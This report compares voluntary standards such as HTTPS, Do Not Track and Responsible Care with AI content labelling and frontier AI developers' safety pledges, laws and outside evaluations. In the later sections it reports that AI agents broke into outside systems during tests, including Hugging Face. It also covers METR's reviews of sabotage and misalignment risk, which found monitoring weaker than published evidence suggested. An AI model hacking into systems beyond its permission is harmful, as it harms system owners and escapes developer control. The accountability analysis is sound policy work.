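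Google and Meta warn that regulation could arrive before the technology is ready and give people too many overlapping labels. Both companies run large platforms, so they have an interest in fewer labels, but they are right that the technology is immature. SB 1000 itself describes provenance technology as "still developing". The usual reply is that a law can require a result without naming a method, and neither EU nor California law names C2PA.

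That reply is only partly convincing. California's platform rule protects provenance data that follows "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body, which in practice favours C2PA. A newer scheme such as Apple's might not qualify until a standards body adopts it. Under the looser wording elsewhere, a company can't easily know whether its watermark is "extraordinarily difficult to remove". Regular revision is probably the best protection, and California revised its law within two months of its start. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000 took effect on 30 September and rewrote the rules on detection tools. Companies that had just built a detector then had to check it against the new rules.

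SB 1000 also removed the threshold of one million monthly users, which increases the burden on small firms. In the EU, the marking duty can apply to a small firm that has not trained a model. Conventus Law's *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice* warns that building a product on someone else's model can be enough, and that many firms become subject to the duty this way without noticing.

Exempting small firms would be a mistake because forgers could use those firms' generators. Making compliance cheap would be better. Anthropic's watermark also applies when businesses reach supported Claude models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services, so a small company that builds a writing tool on Claude usually gets marked text without developing its own watermark. It still has to check its own legal position, as Anthropic tells customers to do. The EU lets authorities consider a firm's size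 when setting fines. About half of the code's July signatories were small or new companies, which suggests that its demands don't deter all such firms.

### When a voluntary scheme needs a law

Several signs suggest that promises alone won't be enough:

- Adoption slows once the companies with the most to gain have joined. Content Credentials followed this pattern in 2025.
- Companies have a working method but leave it unused for fear of losing customers to competitors, as OpenAI probably did with its text watermark.
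- The companies that pay for the scheme get little of its benefit, as with platforms and labels.
- A few holdouts can defeat the purpose. This is true of generators if the aim is to stop deliberate deception.

Other signs suggest that a law is unnecessary, or would come too early:

- Customers pay for the feature, and it works for them whether or not others adopt it. A news agency that buys signing cameras to track its own pictures is an example.
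- Adoption keeps growing without a deadline, and outsiders can verify the growth.
- Companies are trying but nobody has a reliable method. Money for research and independent testing would then do more good than a fine.
- Compulsory use would endanger people who have good reasons to stay out, such as anonymous witnesses.

The signs can conflict, as they do for text watermarking. Companies had a usable method but held it back, and the method is easy to defeat. A law was needed to get it into use, but lawmakers should be ready to narrow the duty if independent tests show that the marks mainly catch people who weren't trying to hide anything. Platform labelling is simpler. The case for a law is strong because the basic method exists and most platforms still discard the marks.

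## Testing the explanation on HTTPS, Do Not Track and Responsible Care

We cannot tell from Content Credentials alone why companies mark files willingly but preserve marks reluctantly, because costs, public pressure and laws all changed within a few years of each other. The known outcomes of three older voluntary standards offer some help. HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, now protects nearly every page load. Websites largely ignored Do Not Track, a browser signal that a user did not want to be tracked. Chemical companies joined Responsible Care, their industry's safety programme, but for most of its first decade members cut toxic emissions no faster than other firms. The comparison suggests that a voluntary standard does best when an outsider can see each failure and penalize it.

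### HTTPS: free certificates, then warnings

HTTPS stops people on the network from reading or altering what passes between a website and its visitor. The website's owner has to obtain, install and renew a certificate, while much of the benefit goes to the visitor. A study that Schneier quotes in *Let's Encrypt Is Making Web Encryption Easier* identifies the cost and complexity of certificates as major barriers to adoption.

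Let's Encrypt, set up by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and the University of Michigan, removed most of that cost. In late 2015 it began issuing free certificates, with software to manage them automatically. By January 2019 it had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names, according to its builders' own paper, *Let's Encrypt* (2019). Let's Encrypt (2017) attributes much of its growth to automation, since it could never have served so many sites if each certificate had required manual work.

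Google's Chrome browser then began warning users about pages that did not use HTTPS. In January 2017 it started to show "Not secure" on unencrypted pages that collected passwords or card numbers. It extended the warning to unencrypted pages where users entered any data that October, and to all other unencrypted pages in July 2018 (VentureBeat, 2018).

| Period | Encrypted share of page loads | Average gain per month |
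|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 to December 2015 | 30% to 39.5% | 0.4 points |
| December 2015 to August 2016 | 39.5% to 46% | 0.8 points |
| August 2016 to mid-2018 | 46% to 75% | 1.3 points |

The first and last shares are Firefox figures from Increment, and Josh Aas of Let's Encrypt gave the middle two to eWeek. Growth doubled after the free certificates arrived and sped up again around the time of Chrome's warnings. The certificates and warnings don't explain all of this acceleration. Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about government surveillance had already made encryption more urgent, and Google had started favouring encrypted sites in the summer of 2014, as Help Net Security's *Chrome will mark HTTP pages as “not secure”* recounts. New technologies also tend to spread fastest midway through their adoption, even without such interventions.

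The largest websites provide better evidence that the warnings worked. Google's *A milestone for Chrome security* reports that 37 of the top 100 sites used HTTPS by default when the company announced its plan, and 83 did nearly two years later, when the warning reached every unencrypted page. Companies of that size could always afford a certificate, so the arrival of free certificates can hardly explain the change. Most of them switched before that final stage, so the prospect of a warning was probably enough. Smaller sites were slower to switch. Duo cites an analysis by Troy Hunt and Scott Helme in which more than half of the top million sites were still due to be marked "Not secure" in July 2018, although about 73% of page loads were encrypted.

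Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that HTTPS covered 95% to 99% of page visits in Chrome by around 2020, and that progress then stalled. They write that for many of the organisations still sending people through unencrypted pages, switching wasn't especially hard but "simply has not received attention". In October 2026 Chrome started asking users for permission before opening an unencrypted connection to a public site. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that people can overlook a "Not secure" badge, and that the badge appears only after the connection has exposed their data. People can also overlook AI labels that sit in a post's description.

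Google could take this stricter step only because little unencrypted traffic was left. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. If Google had introduced the warnings in late 2015, when about 60% of page loads were unencrypted, people would soon have learned to click through without reading them. A browser that warned about every news picture without Content Credentials in November 2026 would have interrupted readers for more than 99% of news pictures. Let's Encrypt may therefore have mattered partly because it made unencrypted sites rare enough for browsers to warn about them.

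### Do Not Track and its legally binding successor

When Do Not Track was switched on, a browser added a short signal to each request it sent to a website. According to LWN, Internet Explorer added the feature in March 2011, Safari in April 2011 and Chrome in November 2012. Users gave up nothing by sending the signal, but advertising companies that honoured it would lose data they used to target ads. Users also had no easy way to tell whether a site had complied, because the page looked the same either way. The specification let a site state its tracking status in a reply, but users would have had to trust that the statement was true.

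The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, formed a working group in September 2011 to define compliance with Do Not Track. The turning point came in July 2013, when the group rejected a proposal from the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body. Under the proposal, companies would have stopped keeping the specific web addresses a user visited but continued to record presumed interests, such as travel. Perkins Coie (2013), a law firm, reports that the alliance made the proposal in response to rising use of the signal.

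Sites thus had less reason to obey Do Not Track as more visitors used it. A site that obeys the signal loses tracking data on 2% of its audience if 2% of visitors send it, and on half if half do. With HTTPS, each additional site that adopted it made it easier for browsers to pressure the rest.

The alliance later withdrew, saying in a letter published by AdExchanger that it no longer believed the group could produce a workable solution. The Network Advertising Initiative's *It Is Time to Move On from the W3C “Do Not Track” Process* also argued for giving up, and pointed to the tough standards the initiative already set for its members. The complaint had some merit, since nearly two years of talks and thousands of emails had ended in an impasse, but it came from the companies with the most to lose from an agreement. W3C closed the group in January 2019, and its *Tracking Preference Expression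 (DNT)* cites insufficient deployment as the reason for not advancing the standard.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had suggested that tracker blocking or data protection regulators might eventually force companies to comply. Regulation came through a new signal, Global Privacy Control, which tells a business not to sell the user's personal information. Ashkan Soltani and Sebastian Zimmeck proposed it with newspapers, browser makers and privacy groups. By November 2025, California, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey required businesses by law to respect it, according to *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025).

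*Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) tracked how websites responded as California tightened its privacy law. In November 2022, 18 of the sites it followed had published a small file that can declare support for the signal. The number rose to 56 by the following July, when enforcement began, and then stopped growing. By November 2023, 1,350 sites had privacy policies that mentioned the signal or used related terms. Companies clearly responded to the law in writing, but both counts record what companies state, not what they do with the data, so they can't show how much selling the law stopped.

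Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control are similar enough to make a useful comparison, since both come from the browser and companies lose data by honouring either. But they differ in more than legal backing. Global Privacy Control is less restrictive, because a site can still track visitors for its own purposes, and large publishers supported it from the start. Even so, advertisers had refused for years to honour Do Not Track voluntarily, so the law is the most likely reason that companies took Global Privacy Control more seriously.

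### Responsible Care: a promise without expulsions

The Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so a company could meet it by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress. When *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

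King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using emissions data that companies had to report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business. A plant that emitted more than predicted counted as a poor performer. They compared how quickly Responsible Care members and non-members improved from year to year.

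Poor performers were more likely to join Responsible Care. In King and Lenox's main models, members improved more slowly than non-members. When they controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but this test relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Their results therefore provide no evidence that membership helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

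Another of their comparisons shows why a control group matters. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and the association could have presented this as a success for its programme. But after 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than two (0.108 − 0.091 = 0.017). In a 2002 interview with the Duke Chronicle, Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

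Companies chose whether to join, so a firm that expected trouble cutting its pollution might have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) partly addressed this by using conditions at a firm's other plants to predict whether it would join. For instance, political pressure on a plant in New Jersey might push Dow Chemical into the programme, but would not by itself change what a Dow plant emitted in Louisiana. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Their earlier draft had found no average effect on pollution per employee, and increases of 7% to 9% only on some measures. The size of the effect is therefore doubtful, but neither version found the reduction that the programme had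 promised.

The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. A different method gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same. The estimates differ widely, but both point to fewer accidents. The same programme, with the same weak enforcement, did better on accidents than on pollution, probably because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while a slow leak into a river mostly harms other people.

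The industry's reputation benefited as well. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after Responsible Care began. Members could therefore gain from the programme without cutting their emissions.

### Outside certification and the threat of expulsion

From 2005 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, required outside auditors to certify every member. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

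Vidovic and colleagues' 2013 draft contains a likely reason: the auditors checked that a company had a management system, but did not require any particular level of emissions. By 2002, laws also covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so certification had less to add. However, the draft cites two studies of ISO 14001, an international environmental standard with outside audits, in which certified plants cut pollution more than others. King also became more positive about Responsible Care, reporting in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that participants had become more likely to run management systems that reduced toxic chemicals. Outside audits can evidently help in some programmes, but an assessor should ask whether the auditors measure the result that the public cares about. C2PA's conformance program has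 a similar gap, because it examines products but does not check whether platforms keep the marks.

Expelling members seems to affect which firms join a programme. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) describes how he and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes covering more than 4,000 firms. Only the programmes that had expelled members avoided attracting the worst polluters. Lenox presents the link as speculation, and four programmes are too few to confirm it.

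King and Lenox also point to the American nuclear industry, where self-regulation had a better record. The industry's association could pass its assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, and one such case ended in a shutdown. They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge each company but don't belong to the group.

### Four conditions compared

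| Condition | HTTPS | Do Not Track | Responsible Care | Content Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of compliance | Low for most public sites once certificates were free | Little programming, but lost advertising data | High for real cuts, low for paperwork | Low for large generators; platforms risk losing engagement |
| Visibility of failure | The browser detects it on every visit | Users could hardly tell | Accidents were obvious; slow progress on emissions took statistical work to find | Anyone can test an upload, but a viewer can't tell why a mark is missing |
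| A gatekeeper able to punish | Browser makers | None that forced compliance | An association that could expel members but didn't | C2PA can withhold trusted certificates, but has no similar hold over platforms |
| Legal backing | No general mandate | None; four US states back its successor | Laws gradually covered most of the same activities | EU and Californian marking duties since August 2026; Californian platform duty from January 2027 |

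A visible failure and an independent gatekeeper are the conditions with the most support, and they seem to work together. Chrome could detect an unencrypted page automatically, and Google lost little by telling visitors about it. The chemical association answered to the companies it was supposed to discipline, and antitrust law also limits how harshly competitors may punish each other. C2PA's steering committee has the same weakness, because several of its members run the platforms that discard marks. A browser maker could pressure platforms from outside, but Google would have to be willing to embarrass YouTube, which it owns.

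A standard's low cost helps adoption only if complying also causes little loss of income. Reading the Do Not Track signal took little work, but advertisers resisted because obeying it threatened their business. Large generators are in much the same position as website owners after 2015, with a cheap tool and little to lose, whereas platforms look more like the advertisers.

HTTPS shows that a standard can succeed without a general legal mandate. But no one has the leverage over platforms that Chrome had over websites, and the contrast between Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control suggests that a legal duty is the more promising way to get companies to comply when they stand to lose revenue.

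These cases cannot prove a rule, because they were chosen for their known outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 voluntary standards have a strong gatekeeper and five of those succeed, while 20 of the other 80 succeed without one. The success rate is 25% in both groups, so the gatekeeper makes no difference. Someone could still pick one success with a gatekeeper and two failures without one, and conclude that gatekeepers determine success. Three cases are also too few to separate the effects of four conditions, especially as HTTPS had low costs, visible failures and a gatekeeper together. Comparisons within a single case, such as accidents against emissions in Responsible Care, are more informative because more of the background stays the same.

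California's platform duty will allow another comparison of that kind. *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (2024) reports a study with a suitable design, which checked 1,016 websites twice a month from California and four other states. From January 2027, an auditor could upload the same marked files from California and from a state without such a law. If platforms kept the marks only for Californians, the law would be the obvious explanation. If they kept the marks everywhere, the auditor would have to compare uploads from before and after the deadline instead.

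## What frontier AI developers promised and what they kept

Frontier AI developers have kept promises to publish something more reliably than promises to protect, share or stop something. By the end of 2024, the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments showed public evidence for just over half of what they had promised. Of the 20 companies that eventually signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, which include a promise to publish a safety framework, 12 had published one by March 2025. The most demanding promise, Anthropic's to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, lasted until February 2026.

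Outsiders can check more than they could three years ago. Anthropic and OpenAI now let evaluators work inside their companies, and laws in California and the EU require some of what companies used to do voluntarily. But neither of the two big pledges of autumn 2026 has a known penalty for breaking it, and the laws largely let developers decide how much risk is too much.

| Pledge | Companies | Main duties | Means of checking |
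|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Test models, protect their weights, watermark audio and images, report publicly | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | Publish a safety framework; don't build or release a model whose risks exceed its limits | A deadline for publishing, but no inspector |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | The auditor, who reports to the company's own board |
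| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 or 10 | Disclose capabilities and risks; be able to shut models down | A planned common format for publishing test results |

### Four pledges since 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The three-page document covered both watermarking and safety testing. Companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share what they learned about risks, and protect model weights from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-made audio and images, and publish what their models can and can't do.

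The first version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4, so it didn't strictly apply to anything already on sale. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September version instead used each company's own best model as the benchmark. The White House created no way to monitor either version.

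The Seoul commitments were more demanding. In May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next international summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more signed later. Each framework had to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. If a company couldn't do that, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". However, each company chose its own limits, so a company that chose lenient ones could easily keep this promise.

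Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the third pledge on 29 September 2026, after several AI companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Mascellino (2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, while Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

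It calls for four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, including whether they hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. This goes further than Responsible Care's certification because the auditor is supposed to find out whether the controls work, not just whether they exist, although the company still designs them.

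President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and announced no way to enforce it. In early December his AI task force and the companies agreed on dates. LaCasse, citing Semafor, reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the companies should have their internal safety teams and outside evaluation partnerships by 31 December 2026. Internal controls and the independent committees are due by 31 January 2027. Nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a date. The December deadline is also fairly easy to meet, because a company can sign a contract with an auditor long before the auditor examines anything.

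Six weeks after the White House meeting, President Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call. The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and describes the statement as open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the number of governments to nine. It lists nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI without explanation.

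The wording of the Paris Call affects what a company can be held to. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They commit to supporting independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They "acknowledge" the danger that people will strip safeguards out of models, and "recognize" the importance of internal testing and of reporting lines that protect their own researchers. An assessor should score the unqualified commitments and ignore what developers only acknowledge or recognise, since a company can recognise the importance of something without doing it.

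Signatories' shutdown duty covers only operations "within their control". This limit is unavoidable, but it makes the duty much weaker for signatories such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which publish some of their models for anyone to download, than for a company that runs all its models on its own servers.

The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The French and Dutch copies also list verification among the urgent priorities, but the word is missing from the Canadian copy. None of the copies specifies who would verify what. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it lacks enforcement power.

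Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign in Paris. Microsoft did, but it was not among the six at the White House. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all four pledges, so an assessor can conclude little from a company's absence from one list without checking the others. Companies also keep making new pledges. In early December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among those that endorsed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse writes that it is unclear how binding those principles are.

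### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the document's own wording. A company got a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Small differences mean little because a single indicator is worth 3.3 points, which is the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. The two researchers also initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, or about seven per company.

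The individual indicators are more useful than the totals:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which it is unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk listed | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams resources or authority | 2 |
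| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps sell them. Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, got no points for it. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the company scores it reports fit the lower figure.) The second-lowest average, 34.4%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. That low score is harder to excuse, because outsiders have to know about a reward for it to attract reports.

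A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report publicly, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons to keep quiet about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company published something on every security indicator. They conclude that companies should state in future pledges what evidence would count as keeping them, which is hard to dispute.

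Watermarking and provenance had the highest score, 92.2%, but eight companies got full credit without making audio or images that needed a mark. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%, which was still the best result. This fits the history of HTTPS, where adoption rose once outsiders could see who had failed. Anyone can inspect an image for a mark, but nobody outside a company can see how well it guards its model weights. The existing Content Credentials standard probably helped too, since companies could point to their work on it.

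The 53% average understates how well frontier developers scored. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Some of those ten barely develop their own models, so a promise to protect model weights was a poor fit for them.

The scores may also be too generous, because companies earn points for publishing documents. Duball recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the White House signing, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in July 2026. According to emails the newspaper saw, executives had pushed for faster testing, which went ahead without proper security checks. If that account is right, the company that scored highest in 2024 had a serious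 weakness in its testing two years later that counting published policies would not have revealed.

The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, because it scored no companies that hadn't signed. The first seven signatories scored 69.0% on average and the next eight scored 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's business practices already suited the commitments. Nobody has compared signatories with non-signatories, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care.

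### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise is easier to score because each company either published a framework or didn't. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was still a draft. All 12 had signed the Seoul commitments, at the summit or later, so 60% of the 20 signatories had published a framework about a month after the deadline. Mistral and Samsung were among the eight that had not.

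The 12 companies that published frameworks included all the American companies with the strongest models, so the 60 percent figure understates how much of the frontier the frameworks covered. It also overstates how much the public learned, because METR's count includes frameworks regardless of how specific they are. One framework might name a dangerous capability, describe the test for it and state what the company will do if a model passes, while another might only promise to take risks seriously. To judge whether the Seoul promise means anything, an assessor should check whether a framework obliges the company to stop, and whether that obligation is still there a year later.

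### The pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level and the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place.

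On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which omits that unilateral promise. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described the change as reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely concluded it had broken its commitments, and that some of them argued no AI company's safety promises deserve any trust. Mowshowitz thought The Wall Street Journal's headline, that Anthropic had dialled back its safety commitments, left a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong". The criticism continued in November, before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called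 it "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause, The Next Web reported.

Based on the earlier questions for separating defection from inability, it is fairly clear that Anthropic could have kept the promise, because pausing its own work requires nobody else's help. Competition made the promise harder to keep, but not impossible.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic broke its word. It changed the policy openly, and there is no public sign that it had reached a point where the old version required a pause. That looks more like X leaving the Content Authenticity Initiative than like Meta failing to read manifests it had promised to read. But Anthropic had also promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep within limits, and a policy without a unilateral pause is hard to reconcile with that promise.

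A reasonable argument for the change is that if Anthropic alone stopped, less careful companies might take the lead, and the world would be no safer. The old clause also relied on Anthropic's own judgement of whether its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces it with regular risk reports and external review of them, and sets rules for choosing the reviewers and for what they can see. Outsiders can check every few months whether Anthropic is meeting these duties, whereas they could have tested the pause only in a crisis.

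The exchange still removed the part of the policy that would have been hardest to keep. Anthropic's 29 months under the old promise are weak evidence that it would ever have paused, because the promise doesn't seem to have required a pause in that time. The same caution applies to every company whose framework contains a stopping rule it has not yet had to use.

The standard for judging compliance also changes often. Anthropic lists three further versions between April and May 2026, bringing the total to eight since 2023. It deserves credit for publishing marked-up copies that show what changed, but anyone checking its compliance needs to record which version applied at the time.

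### What METR could see

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments before the policy required it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released METR's independent review alongside the report. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match a revision METR had seen in March.

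For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI cooperated with a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

METR's review of 20 October 2026 was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in its report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developer didn't intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

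METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but in a way that is worrying. Suppose a model's risk depends on its capability and the chance that its safeguards fail. If today's models are safe mostly because their capability is low, the risk will rise as models improve, even if the safeguards stay the same. A reader who knew only that the two agreed would miss this.

The review also shows why outside reviewers need access to unpublished evidence. Examples that Anthropic withheld from its public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In November, METR reviewed another part of the same report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help competitors.

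Both companies widened evaluators' access that autumn. In September, Noovo Info's *Tout savoir sur le code de bonne conduite* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, noted that both were giving evaluators access during model development instead of waiting until just before release. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

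OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
| Who gets the access | Six METR staff | Four organisations |
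| Limits on publishing | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions, requests for delay |

The comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' independence. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, because the law requires them, but Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and could presumably end their access. That gives evaluators some reason to be tactful, though METR's October review suggests that it hasn't been particularly tactful so far. Still, two of the leading developers now rely partly on METR, a small organisation, so a gap in its methods could affect the assessment of both.

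These arrangements also put Anthropic and OpenAI closer to meeting the Joint Commitment, which requires an outside evaluation partnership by the end of December. That deadline will be a better test of the other four signatories. In January, an assessor can ask each of those four who its evaluator is, what the evaluator may see, and whether the evaluator may publish criticism without the company's consent.

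### Which promises became law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act build on company frameworks, according to GovAI. The 2023 watermarking promise has also become law in the EU and California, where marking duties began in August 2026.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer above the threshold.

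SB 53 changes the consequences of breaking a promise more than it changes what companies have to promise. A developer that ignores its own framework now breaks the law, but it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company with a pause clause in its framework could therefore drop the clause much as Anthropic did in February.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated a version that follows SB 53 closely and has no such ban. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations.

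The EU goes further, with rules for general-purpose AI models that have applied since 2 August 2025 and that the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before the rules applied have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their providers must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. Fines are capped, as under Article 50, at 3% of worldwide turnover for a large company, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

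A code of practice separate from the transparency code for AI-generated content gives companies a way to show that they comply with the law. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. As with the transparency code, a company that doesn't sign still has to obey the law.

| Promise | California's SB 53 | EU rules for the riskiest models | What stays voluntary |
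|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Required | The code asks for one, and for a public summary if needed | How strict the limits are |
| Test for severe risks | Must describe the tests and summarise results | Required | Much of the choice of tests |
| Protect model weights | Must describe the measures | Required | In California, how strong they are |
| Use outside evaluators | Must disclose how far it did | The code expects it, with exceptions | Access as deep as METR's at Anthropic |
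| Stop if safeguards fall short | Only if its own framework says so | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Stopping before an authority steps in |

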